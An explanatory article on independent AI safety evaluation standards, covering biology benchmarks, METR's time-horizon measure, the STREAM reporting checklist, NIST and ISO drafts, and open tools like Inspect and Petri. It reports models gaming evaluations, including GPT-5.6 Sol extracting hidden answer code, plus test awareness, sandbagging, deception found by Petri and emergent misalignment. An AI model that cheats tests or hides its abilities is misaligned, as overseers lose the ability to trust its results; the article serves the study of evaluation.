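# Independent and Open Research in AI Safety Evaluation Standards

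## What are AI safety evaluations and standards, and who counts as independent?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, run these tests before a release and sometimes after it. Government institutes, non-profit groups and academics run them too. If a model does well on tests of hacking or virology, its developer may train it to refuse certain requests, restrict who can use it, or hold it back. An evaluation standard is an agreed rule for running, reporting or judging these tests. Standards for the most capable models are new, and much of the evidence behind them comes from people who don't work for the developers.

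### One biology test, taken apart

Governments and developers worry that a model could help someone grow or alter a dangerous virus. Testers can't let people try this, so they need substitute tests. From 2 to 9 April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, access to two checkpoints (saved versions) of the then-unreleased GPT-5.5. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions, so SecureBio could test what the model could answer without them as well as what a customer could get from it.

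Part of the work used benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. The best known of SecureBio's is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of them about why an experiment has gone wrong. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped to develop it. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, which sounds like a poor exam mark until one learns that, as SecureBio reported, none of the human experts who took the test did better. (Experts often answer only a subset of the questions, so the comparison is looser than it sounds.)

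Fixed questions allow comparison between companies and over time, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that no other type of evaluation makes this easy. But answering questions about virology lab work is different from doing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because they don't mirror real use. The institute, a government body, also describes a more direct method, the human uplift study. Researchers give one group an AI and another group existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well they do a harmless stand-in task. This comes closest to measuring whether the model helps people. It can also take several weeks, longer than the eight days SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

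Red teaming means searching for failures by acting as an adversary or a careless user would. Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the two checkpoints. The model mostly steered dangerous questions towards generalities, though giving an innocent-sounding purpose could weaken its refusals. This was only partly red teaming, because the scientists did not systematically try to jailbreak the model (trick it into bypassing its safeguards). SecureBio said it was unsure how well those safeguards would work against a highly motivated user.

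Results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester didn't try hard enough, or that the model declined to answer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model released in June 2026, gives an example. One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The version meant for launch refused. A variant without the trained-in refusals set the highest score SecureBio had seen on the task, although the method it found was already known and would be inconvenient to carry out. A tester with access only to the launch version would have learned that the refusal worked, but almost nothing about the model's ability to do the task.

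Refusals also make models harder to rank. On SecureBio's molecular biology benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and refused no questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions but did better on those it answered. Which model ranks higher depends on whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer, which is the kind of question an evaluation standard is meant to settle.

Most readers find such results in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares several system cards with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than 5 of 19 for any test. Developers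 also reported the same test, SecureBio's virology test, in different ways. Such differences in reporting can remove the comparability that makes benchmarks attractive.

### Formal standards, legal codes and customs

A formal standards body could in principle decide how to count a refusal. ISO and IEC write standards internationally, and CEN and CENELEC write them for Europe. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contributes drafts. So far, their documents on AI testing are general. According to the AI Standards Hub's summary, an ISO/IEC specification on the quality of AI systems gives no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system. An ISO/IEC draft on verification and validation describes families of methods, such as mathematical proof and simulation. NIST has outlined a "zero draft" on AI testing, a starting text for ISO/IEC to develop. NIST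 does not expect it to prescribe specific methods, since the methods are changing too fast.

That caution is reasonable, but it leaves a gap for the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, through which large developers work together on safety, recommended that NIST fill it with an appendix on testing advanced general-purpose AI (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, 2025). A high-level framework of the kind NIST has in mind would still not establish what SecureBio should do about Opus 4.

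Laws and official codes are a second kind of standard. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can follow its voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply. California and New York have also passed laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that the EU code fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended system behaviour, and that the two state laws cover them only in part. The heads of six companies signed a looser accord at the White House in September 2026, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no law yet requires developers to bring in outsiders, and the AI Act only recommends it.

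The third kind is custom, a practice that spreads because others copy it. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, wrote AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for an outside assessment, and several evaluators, including SecureBio, have adopted it voluntarily. Software can spread practices in the same way. The AI Security Institute wrote a program called Inspect for its own evaluations and then published it for free. SecureBio used Inspect to run its agent tests of GPT-5.5, in which the model used tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

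Some documents fall between these kinds. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance to third-party evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It has government backing but is advisory. It may still matter a good deal. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms on access, evaluation and disclosure as "soft law" that shapes what later, formal oversight can realistically demand.

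### Who does the testing

In first-party testing, a developer tests its own system. OpenAI, for example, had trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology create and validate data for its biology evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) treats internal work as the core of risk assessment. In its account, company teams assess the model's capabilities and then the safeguards, and third parties confirm or supplement their findings "in appropriate contexts".

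SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 was commissioned third-party testing, done at the developer's invitation. A third-party evaluator is a person or organization that neither built nor bought the system. Developers involve third parties in different ways. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) recounts an October 2024 workshop where Lama Ahmad of OpenAI distinguished red teaming by a network of recruited experts, assessments by specialists such as the government institutes, and independent research that the company supports.

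Uninvited testers work without asking developers for permission, using products that anyone can use or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments rely on public products and public information. The norms for such work are unsettled. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop about attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. He said that conventional security testing has rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when, whereas his own procedure in AI amounted to writing a paper and posting it online.

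Carlini's employer was itself a developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models despite being competitors. A third-party tester is outside the company under test but may still have a stake in the result.

Several outside bodies recur throughout this subject:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, tests how far models can act on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments.
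- Apollo Research studies whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- Transluce, also a non-profit, builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents and investigates how well developers' own tests catch conduct such as deception.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how outsiders should audit developers; Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is based there.
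- SecureBio tests biological capabilities and safeguards, and SecureBio also has contracts to build evaluations for the European Commission and the US government.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government, before and after release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is its American counterpart.
- Academic groups, among them Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, build benchmarks and study the rules that govern outside testing.

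Some of these bodies now work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

### Independent does not mean open

Independence depends on who controls the methods, the conclusions and what gets published, while openness depends on whether other people can inspect, repeat and reuse the work. People often discuss the two together, but in practice research can easily have one without the other.

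SecureBio is fairly independent but not very open. Under its published principles, it controls its own analysis, and developers cannot remove unfavourable findings. It also keeps some test questions entirely private, withholds hazardous material, and gives developers summary scores instead of results on particular tasks. It has good reasons for this secrecy, since a developer that saw the questions could train its model on them, and a published answer key to dangerous virology might reach someone who would misuse it. However, outsiders must therefore take part of the work on trust.

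Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit for attacking AI systems, is open but comes from a developer. The company's internal red team wrote it and published it for anyone to use. Inspect is also open, but it comes from a government body. Independence is a matter of degree. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum, for example, supported the creation of the virology test, according to its *Latest from the FMF*.

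### Why METR said it had not audited GPT-4

METR's early work was independent and largely secret, and people mistook it for auditing. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) recounts that in the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. On 30 May 2024 Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, published a clarification that METR "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". She called the 2023 exercises informal pilots or research collaborations.

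Her reasons show what an audit would have needed. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform the decision to release the model. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI had already acknowledged this in its GPT-4 system card, noting that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version.

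Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation, and verification as confirming whether a particular claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination of a company's activities, records and technology, done so that others can rely on its claims or on its compliance with a standard. They argue that auditing frontier developers requires deep access to non-public information. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 was an evaluation under these definitions. An auditor would also have asked whether the filters OpenAI turned off for the test worked in the released product, and whether OpenAI followed its own safety policy in deciding to launch.

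Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, so what counts as an audit is not entirely clear even in their own usage. The AI Security Institute is wary of treating an independent evaluation as certification that a system is safe, because it considers the science too immature for that.

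### Why not leave it to the developers?

The basic argument for outside evaluators is that developers have an incentive to test their own models too leniently. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, complained at the 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A developer wants to release its model, preferably before its rivals do, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even a scrupulous team can share its colleagues' blind spots. Before release, the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed, which is some evidence that outside testing helps.

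The basic reply is that developers know their systems best. They know how they trained the model, which prompts and tools get the most out of it, and what went wrong in earlier tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) starts from this gap in understanding between developers and outside evaluators and aims to narrow it. Outside evaluators mostly accept that the gap exists. The AI Security Institute wants technical discussions with a developer's staff and the results of internal tests, and SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to elicit GPT-5.6 Sol's full capabilities but decided for itself which methods to use.

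The reply supports giving developers a role in outside testing, but not the last word, since a company that shares its knowledge with an evaluator still has a product to sell. Anthropic's own analogy, as reported in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, is consistent with this: a large bank understands its risks better than any outside observer, and regulators station examiners inside it for that very reason. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a regulator chooses the examiners it sends to a bank, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* points out.

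## How does a research result become an evaluation standard?

A research result usually passes through several groups before it becomes a standard. Researchers publish a finding and a method that others can repeat, and someone writes software to run it. AI developers then report the results in their system cards. Government bodies include the method, or the principles behind it, in written guidance, and eventually a standards body or legislature may formalize it. The early steps can take months, but the last is much slower. NIST published an outline of a standard on AI testing in July 2025 and still listed it as an outline in August 2026.

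Two pieces of outside research got through the early steps and then slowed down. One is METR's time horizon, which measures how much AI agents can do on their own. The other is STREAM, a set of reporting criteria; OpenAI's o3 report met only about half of them.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A benchmark score of 60% helps to rank models, but it doesn't tell a reader how much work a model could take over. METR therefore expresses performance in human working time. It collects tasks in software engineering and research and establishes how long each one takes a skilled person. It then has an AI agent attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. (On a logarithmic scale the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from four hours to eight, so a few very long tasks don't dominate the fit.) The curve can be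 written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the fraction comes to one half, so the horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and *β* is 1. The curve then gives it a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 80% on a fifteen-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do whatever a person does in an hour. Nor does it describe how long the model itself can keep running.

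METR published the method in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ten months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the measure, enlarging the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raising the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model hadn't changed, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and most of the new estimates fall within the old margins of error.

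So the unit depends somewhat on the tasks, and the long tasks are the least certain part. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest and estimated the rest. It re-tested old models on the new tasks, as the careful keeper of a standard should, but could do this for only 14 of 33. Developers had withdrawn some of the others from public use. A measure that depends on commercial models can lose its reference points when companies retire them.

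The time horizon has become a standard by custom. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data for free, and it now runs the tasks on Inspect, the UK institute's free software, after retiring its own program. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the group evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2025, as well as Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's fixed tasks and scoring as a good way to compare systems. But the measure still depends heavily on METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the group may skip some releases because it has limited capacity.

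### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a number. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

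The horizon then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each row has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

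METR's rule gives 11.3 hours, but METR declined to call any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The rule works only on cheating that somebody detects, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The problem had already come up with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI writes in its playbook that METR first estimated a horizon of roughly 13 hours, and that human review of the successes lowered it to about 6 hours.

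METR still had to assess risk, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the level that OpenAI calls "Critical" for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The judgement seems reasonable, but this is a different kind of evidence from an independent measurement.

### STREAM and what a developer should disclose

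METR at least published all three figures and the treatment behind each, so readers could see how much the figure depended on the treatment. System cards often omit such details. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Seven of the eight authors came from METR, SecureBio, Stanford HAI and GovAI, an AI governance research organization, and the eighth was independent. The group consulted 23 experts, some of whom worked for frontier AI companies.

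Their checklist has six parts:

- **Threat relevance.** The developer explains which threat the test bears on and what score would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and prints a sample question with a response.
- **Construction and grading.** This covers the number and format of the questions, where the grading criteria came from, and who or what did the grading. If people graded the answers, the report should state how far they agreed. If a model did, it should state whether anyone checked the model against human graders or other automated ones.
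- **Elicitation.** The developer names the exact version tested, the safeguards switched on at the time, and the techniques used to bring out the model's abilities.
- **Model performance.** Besides an average or a maximum, readers should get the uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other test conditions.
- **Baseline.** The developer describes the people whose scores serve as a comparison and how it got their best work out of them, or explains why there is no human comparison.
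- **Interpretation.** The developer states its overall conclusion and what evidence would overturn it, predicts near-term performance, and reports how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they notably disagreed.

Even reporting details that seem fussy can affect how readers interpret a score. For its o3 report, OpenAI changed the questions in ProtocolQA, a published benchmark about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could no longer compare the score with earlier ProtocolQA results, and they would not know this unless OpenAI described the change. McCaslin and colleagues compare their checklist to CONSORT, the guidelines for reporting clinical trials.

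To score a report, a reader checks each benchmark separately against the questions that apply to it. If a model graded the answers, for instance, the reader skips the questions about human graders. A report can meet a criterion in full, in part or not at all, and the reader can apply the interpretation questions once to the whole report. The o3 report had a different result for each benchmark because each was scored separately. If a detail would help someone build a weapon, the developer can leave it out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body.

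The STREAM score measures only disclosure, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and still score well. McCaslin and colleagues accept this limit, and objections to the test itself belong in a separate review of the method. They also think STREAM could be extended fairly easily to areas such as cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. That looks optimistic after GPT-5.6 Sol, because the 2025 checklist has no question about cheating. This gap is minor when a model answers written questions about virology, but it matters a great deal when an agent has hours to look around a computer.

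### What governments have written down

The international network of government AI institutes has moved faster than the formal standards bodies. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on eight general points, which are listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members thought report templates like STREAM's were useful but could not agree on how flexible a template should be. They also left open how much evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities. Canada's institute later argued for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for material such as hazardous datasets and jailbreaking methods.

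By July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had turned the shared points into guidance for third-party evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). Its most concrete advice concerns elicitation. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until a model does well on a set of questions, and then reports the score on those same questions, will overstate the model's ability. The network therefore tells evaluators to divide a benchmark into three separate sets: a handful of questions, perhaps two to five, for exploring; 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings; and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but the network describes failing to keep the sets separate as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

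The network's members drew on their own work and on a draft from NIST. Their bibliography of 27 works also includes a good deal of outside research, such as two guides from METR, a paper from the research organization RAND on rigorous model evaluations, and studies of agent testing by Princeton researchers and others. It does not include STREAM, although the guidance covers many of the same topics, such as documenting safeguards and checking automated graders against people.

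The guidance leaves out much of the hardest testing. It covers automated tests, mostly of capability, in which software or another AI model scores the answers. The network excluded red teaming, human uplift studies, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and tests of agents. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft, METR's protocol and two academic papers. METR's work has thus entered official guidance as a reference, alongside a government document, on a subject the network has not yet covered. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies agents as a priority for the network's next documents.

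Interpreting results is also out of scope, so the GPT-5.6 Sol problem remains unresolved. The network advises evaluators on how to prevent and detect cheating, for example by cutting off internet access or scanning transcripts, but not on how to score the cheating they find. It asks them to record whether safeguards were on, but doesn't specify whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Two evaluators could both follow the advice and still rank GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4 differently on SecureBio's test.

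### NIST's drafts and the formal standards bodies

The NIST draft behind the network's guidance is AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote it, drawing on measurement research and its experience testing models with leading American AI organizations. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. NIST (2026) described the network's San Diego consensus as reflecting many of the center's efforts, including this draft.

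A companion report by NIST researchers, AI 800-3, covers statistics. A benchmark contains only some of the possible questions, so a model's score depends partly on which ones were included. NIST recommends a type of statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and how uncertain the overall result is. Its researchers tried this approach on 22 language models with three public benchmarks. A third document, AI 200-2, came out as a draft in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage procedure for organizations to design tests for their own purposes.

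All of this guidance is voluntary, and a text has to go through another process to become an international standard. In its "zero draft" project, NIST collects public comments, writes a full draft and submits it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. If the committees take up the draft, they can change it as they see fit. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) states that the agency will then have no special influence over the result. The first full zero draft, on public documentation of models and datasets, appeared in July 2026, with comments open until mid-September. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* has not reached the full-draft stage.

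ISO and IEC rely on experts nominated by national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC work similarly, through a joint committee that writes European standards to support the AI Act. Outside researchers can take part through their national body or comment on a draft, but somebody has to pay for their time, and few small evaluation groups can spare a person for years of committee work. For general-purpose models, the EU has meanwhile used its Code of Practice, under which evaluations must be valid and reproducible.

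Reporting standards such as STREAM look like better candidates for formal adoption than any particular benchmark or threshold, because disclosure rules should last longer. METR rebuilt its task set after ten months, and about five months later the rebuilt set could not properly measure a new model. If ISO had adopted the 2025 version, evaluators might now be formally required to use an obsolete test. A rule requiring evaluators to state how they scored cheating, and what the result would have been had they scored it differently, would have made sense for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it will probably make sense for their successors.

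### When developers write the standards

Developers have been writing their own guidance while the committees work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways outside assessors can help. They can confirm a developer's results, for instance by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the same safety claims with different methods, as METR and Apollo Research do. They can also supply expertise the company lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. The Forum acknowledges that technical standards for this work don't yet exist, and says its report describes what its members do or have considered.

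OpenAI's playbook, from May 2026, is more technical and aims more openly to influence national and international standards. Its main point is that a test measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier material to keep the relevant parts available to the model. In tests by the AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator with a basic harness and a small token budget could therefore mistakenly report that a model lacks an ability.

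OpenAI wants evaluators to state which kind of claim their results support. Measuring the most a model can do requires the strongest credible harness, while comparing models fairly requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for all of them. Evaluators should also explain how they looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty questions and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly. OpenAI also asks them to disclose how confirmed cheating affected the score, which METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol a month later.

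This is good advice, and it suggests that developers' knowledge of their own systems is as useful for writing standards as for testing. Before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its harness. Without it, an evaluator might well have underestimated the model. The advice also isn't obviously self-serving, because stronger elicitation tends to produce higher scores for dangerous abilities, which can oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay a release.

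Developers have valuable experience, but so do outsiders, who supplied several of the playbook's best examples. METR found the cheating in GPT-5.4, the AI Security Institute measured the effect of bigger budgets, and Apollo Research found signs that GPT-5.5 often recognized a test of its alignment.

The stronger objection is to how much developers decide for themselves. According to the Forum, developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deep the work should go, and they give assessors only the minimum information necessary. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because customers use Codex too, but it also makes an OpenAI product part of the test of OpenAI's models.

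A comparison with STREAM makes the objection more specific. OpenAI's list of what reports should contain covers the claim, tasks, system, budget, elicitation and validity checks. It omits three things that McCaslin and colleagues ask for in STREAM: what score would count as dangerous, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. Those are the questions most likely to embarrass a company that launched too soon, though a company can leave them out of its guidance without acting in bad faith. The Forum does discuss outside review of the reasoning behind a release, but as something a developer may choose to commission.

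Developers should therefore have a large say in how to run a test and a much smaller one in what they must reveal about it. STREAM roughly followed this approach. Outsiders drafted it in consultation with people at the companies, but they had no power to make anyone use it.

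## What do open tools, public tests and open-weight models contribute?

Use of Inspect, the UK institute's free software, is also voluntary, and it has spread because it saves evaluators work. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a typical case. Apollo had built its own framework and run tens of thousands of samples on it, but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid solving engineering problems that other groups had already solved. METR has also switched, and calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations in a statement on the UK AI Security Institute's website.

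Shared software also makes disagreements easier to settle, because when two groups test the same model and get different scores, each can see what the other did.

### Inside an Inspect test

An Inspect test has three parts. Each row of the dataset pairs an input, usually a question, with a target, which is either the correct answer or guidance for the grader. The solver produces an answer. The simplest sends the question to the model and collects the reply, while a more complex one gives the model tools and lets it work for hours as an agent. The scorer compares the answer with the target.

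The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* includes an example based on the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether someone can infer another person's false beliefs. In one row of the dataset, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the target answer is "pantry". The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise and revise its answer. Because the reply may be a paragraph rather than a single word, a language model scores it by checking it against the target.

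The whole test takes about a dozen lines of code. An evaluator can run it on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or on an open-weight model on their own computer, by changing the model name in the command. They can also delete the self-criticism step and see whether the score falls. Inspect writes a log of each run, and a viewer shows the overall result and what happened on each question.

### What a score of 60% means

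Suppose an agent solves 120 of 200 tasks. Its score is 60%, but another 200 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different number. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

Here *p* is the share of successes and *n* is the number of tasks. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 67%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many tasks. The formula assumes the tasks are independent, so two hundred variations on twenty themes would provide less information than it implies.

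Now suppose a second model solves 130 of the tasks, or 65%. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, so a five-point lead could easily be luck. But both models attempted the same tasks, and the logs show which tasks each model solved, which can't be worked out from the two percentages alone. If the second model solved 15 tasks that the first failed, and failed 5 that the first solved, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points and the lead is probably real.

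Adding tasks reduces sampling error but doesn't correct mistakes in the set-up. For example, the first agent may have found the right answer in 12 of its 80 failures but written "one half" where the scorer expected "0.5". A better scorer would raise its score to 66%, and a prompt specifying the answer format might do the same. If a calculator then lets the agent solve ten more tasks, its score reaches 71%, which is outside the original interval even though the model hasn't changed.

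Someone who saw only the two evaluators' scores, 60% and 71%, might conclude that the model had improved. With the code and both logs, they could list the tasks on which the results differ, read the answers, and find the calculator and the faulty scorer. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*, a collection of ready-made tests, relies on such checks, and its maintainers ask anyone who finds a problem with a test to upload the logs that show it.

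Other researchers can also reuse published records for their own purposes. METR released MALT, a dataset of examples of model behaviour that threatens the integrity of evaluations. The UK institute then used it to test how reliably different monitors catch such behaviour.

### Other tools, and who looks after them

Inspect is a general framework, while several other open tools have narrower purposes. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, runs established academic benchmarks in a uniform way. On multiple-choice questions, it can compare the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, which is easy with an open-weight model but often impossible with a commercial one. Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) measures properties such as bias and robustness alongside accuracy, so readers can see weaknesses that may not show up in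 an overall score. Microsoft's PyRIT automates parts of red teaming, so it is more useful for finding failures than for ranking models.

Petri automates the search for bad behavior in AI models. A tester writes a short instruction describing a situation, and an AI agent plays it out in conversations with the model under test. Anthropic's *Petri* reports a first run on 14 models with 111 instructions, which produced cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and help with human misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the situations more realistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. *Petri 2.0* also mentions the UK institute as a user.

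All this software is free to use, but somebody has to pay for it. British taxpayers have helped pay for Inspect, and its creator, JJ Allaire, says hundreds of users have contributed code. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains Inspect Evals. HELM comes from a university, but Stanford HAI lists OpenAI's collaboration on it as one way the company supports outside research.

Anthropic has transferred Petri, its AI testing tool, to the non-profit Meridian Labs. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that writes the standard test of its own products has a conflict of interest, and the transfer reduces it. The open code also helps, because rivals can check whether the scenarios favour Claude. Anthropic explains that a recent add-on tests models with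 the instructions and surrounding software they would have in real use.

Allaire founded Meridian Labs, so two important tools now depend partly on the same small group of people. Shared code can also spread mistakes. If Inspect had a subtle fault in handling tool calls, METR, Apollo and the UK institute could all reproduce one another's wrong result. This is a reason to repeat important tests in a second framework, but hardly a reason for every group to go back to writing its own.

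### What open weights allow

Most people use commercial models through an API, a connection that sends their questions to the developer's computers and returns the answers. Evaluators who have the weights can study the model itself as well as its answers, and they have four advantages over evaluators who have only API access.

Researchers can download an open-weight model and keep a version that doesn't change or disappear, as some of the older commercial models in METR's time-horizon series did. They also control how they fine-tune it. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but they decide which models and settings to offer. Researchers can also access an open-weight model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Another laboratory can repeat an experiment with the same weights, training data and settings.

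Even with open weights, exact replication can be hard in practice. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many researchers rent access to them from hosting companies, whose software can subtly degrade a model's performance. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, describes this degradation as hard to detect or rule out. Open weights also let anyone remove a model's safeguards, which raises the question of whether the developer that released the weights is liable.

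### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated subjects. Research on it makes use of all four advantages, although the work began with a closed model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity. They didn't see this behaviour when they fine-tuned the model on secure code instead.

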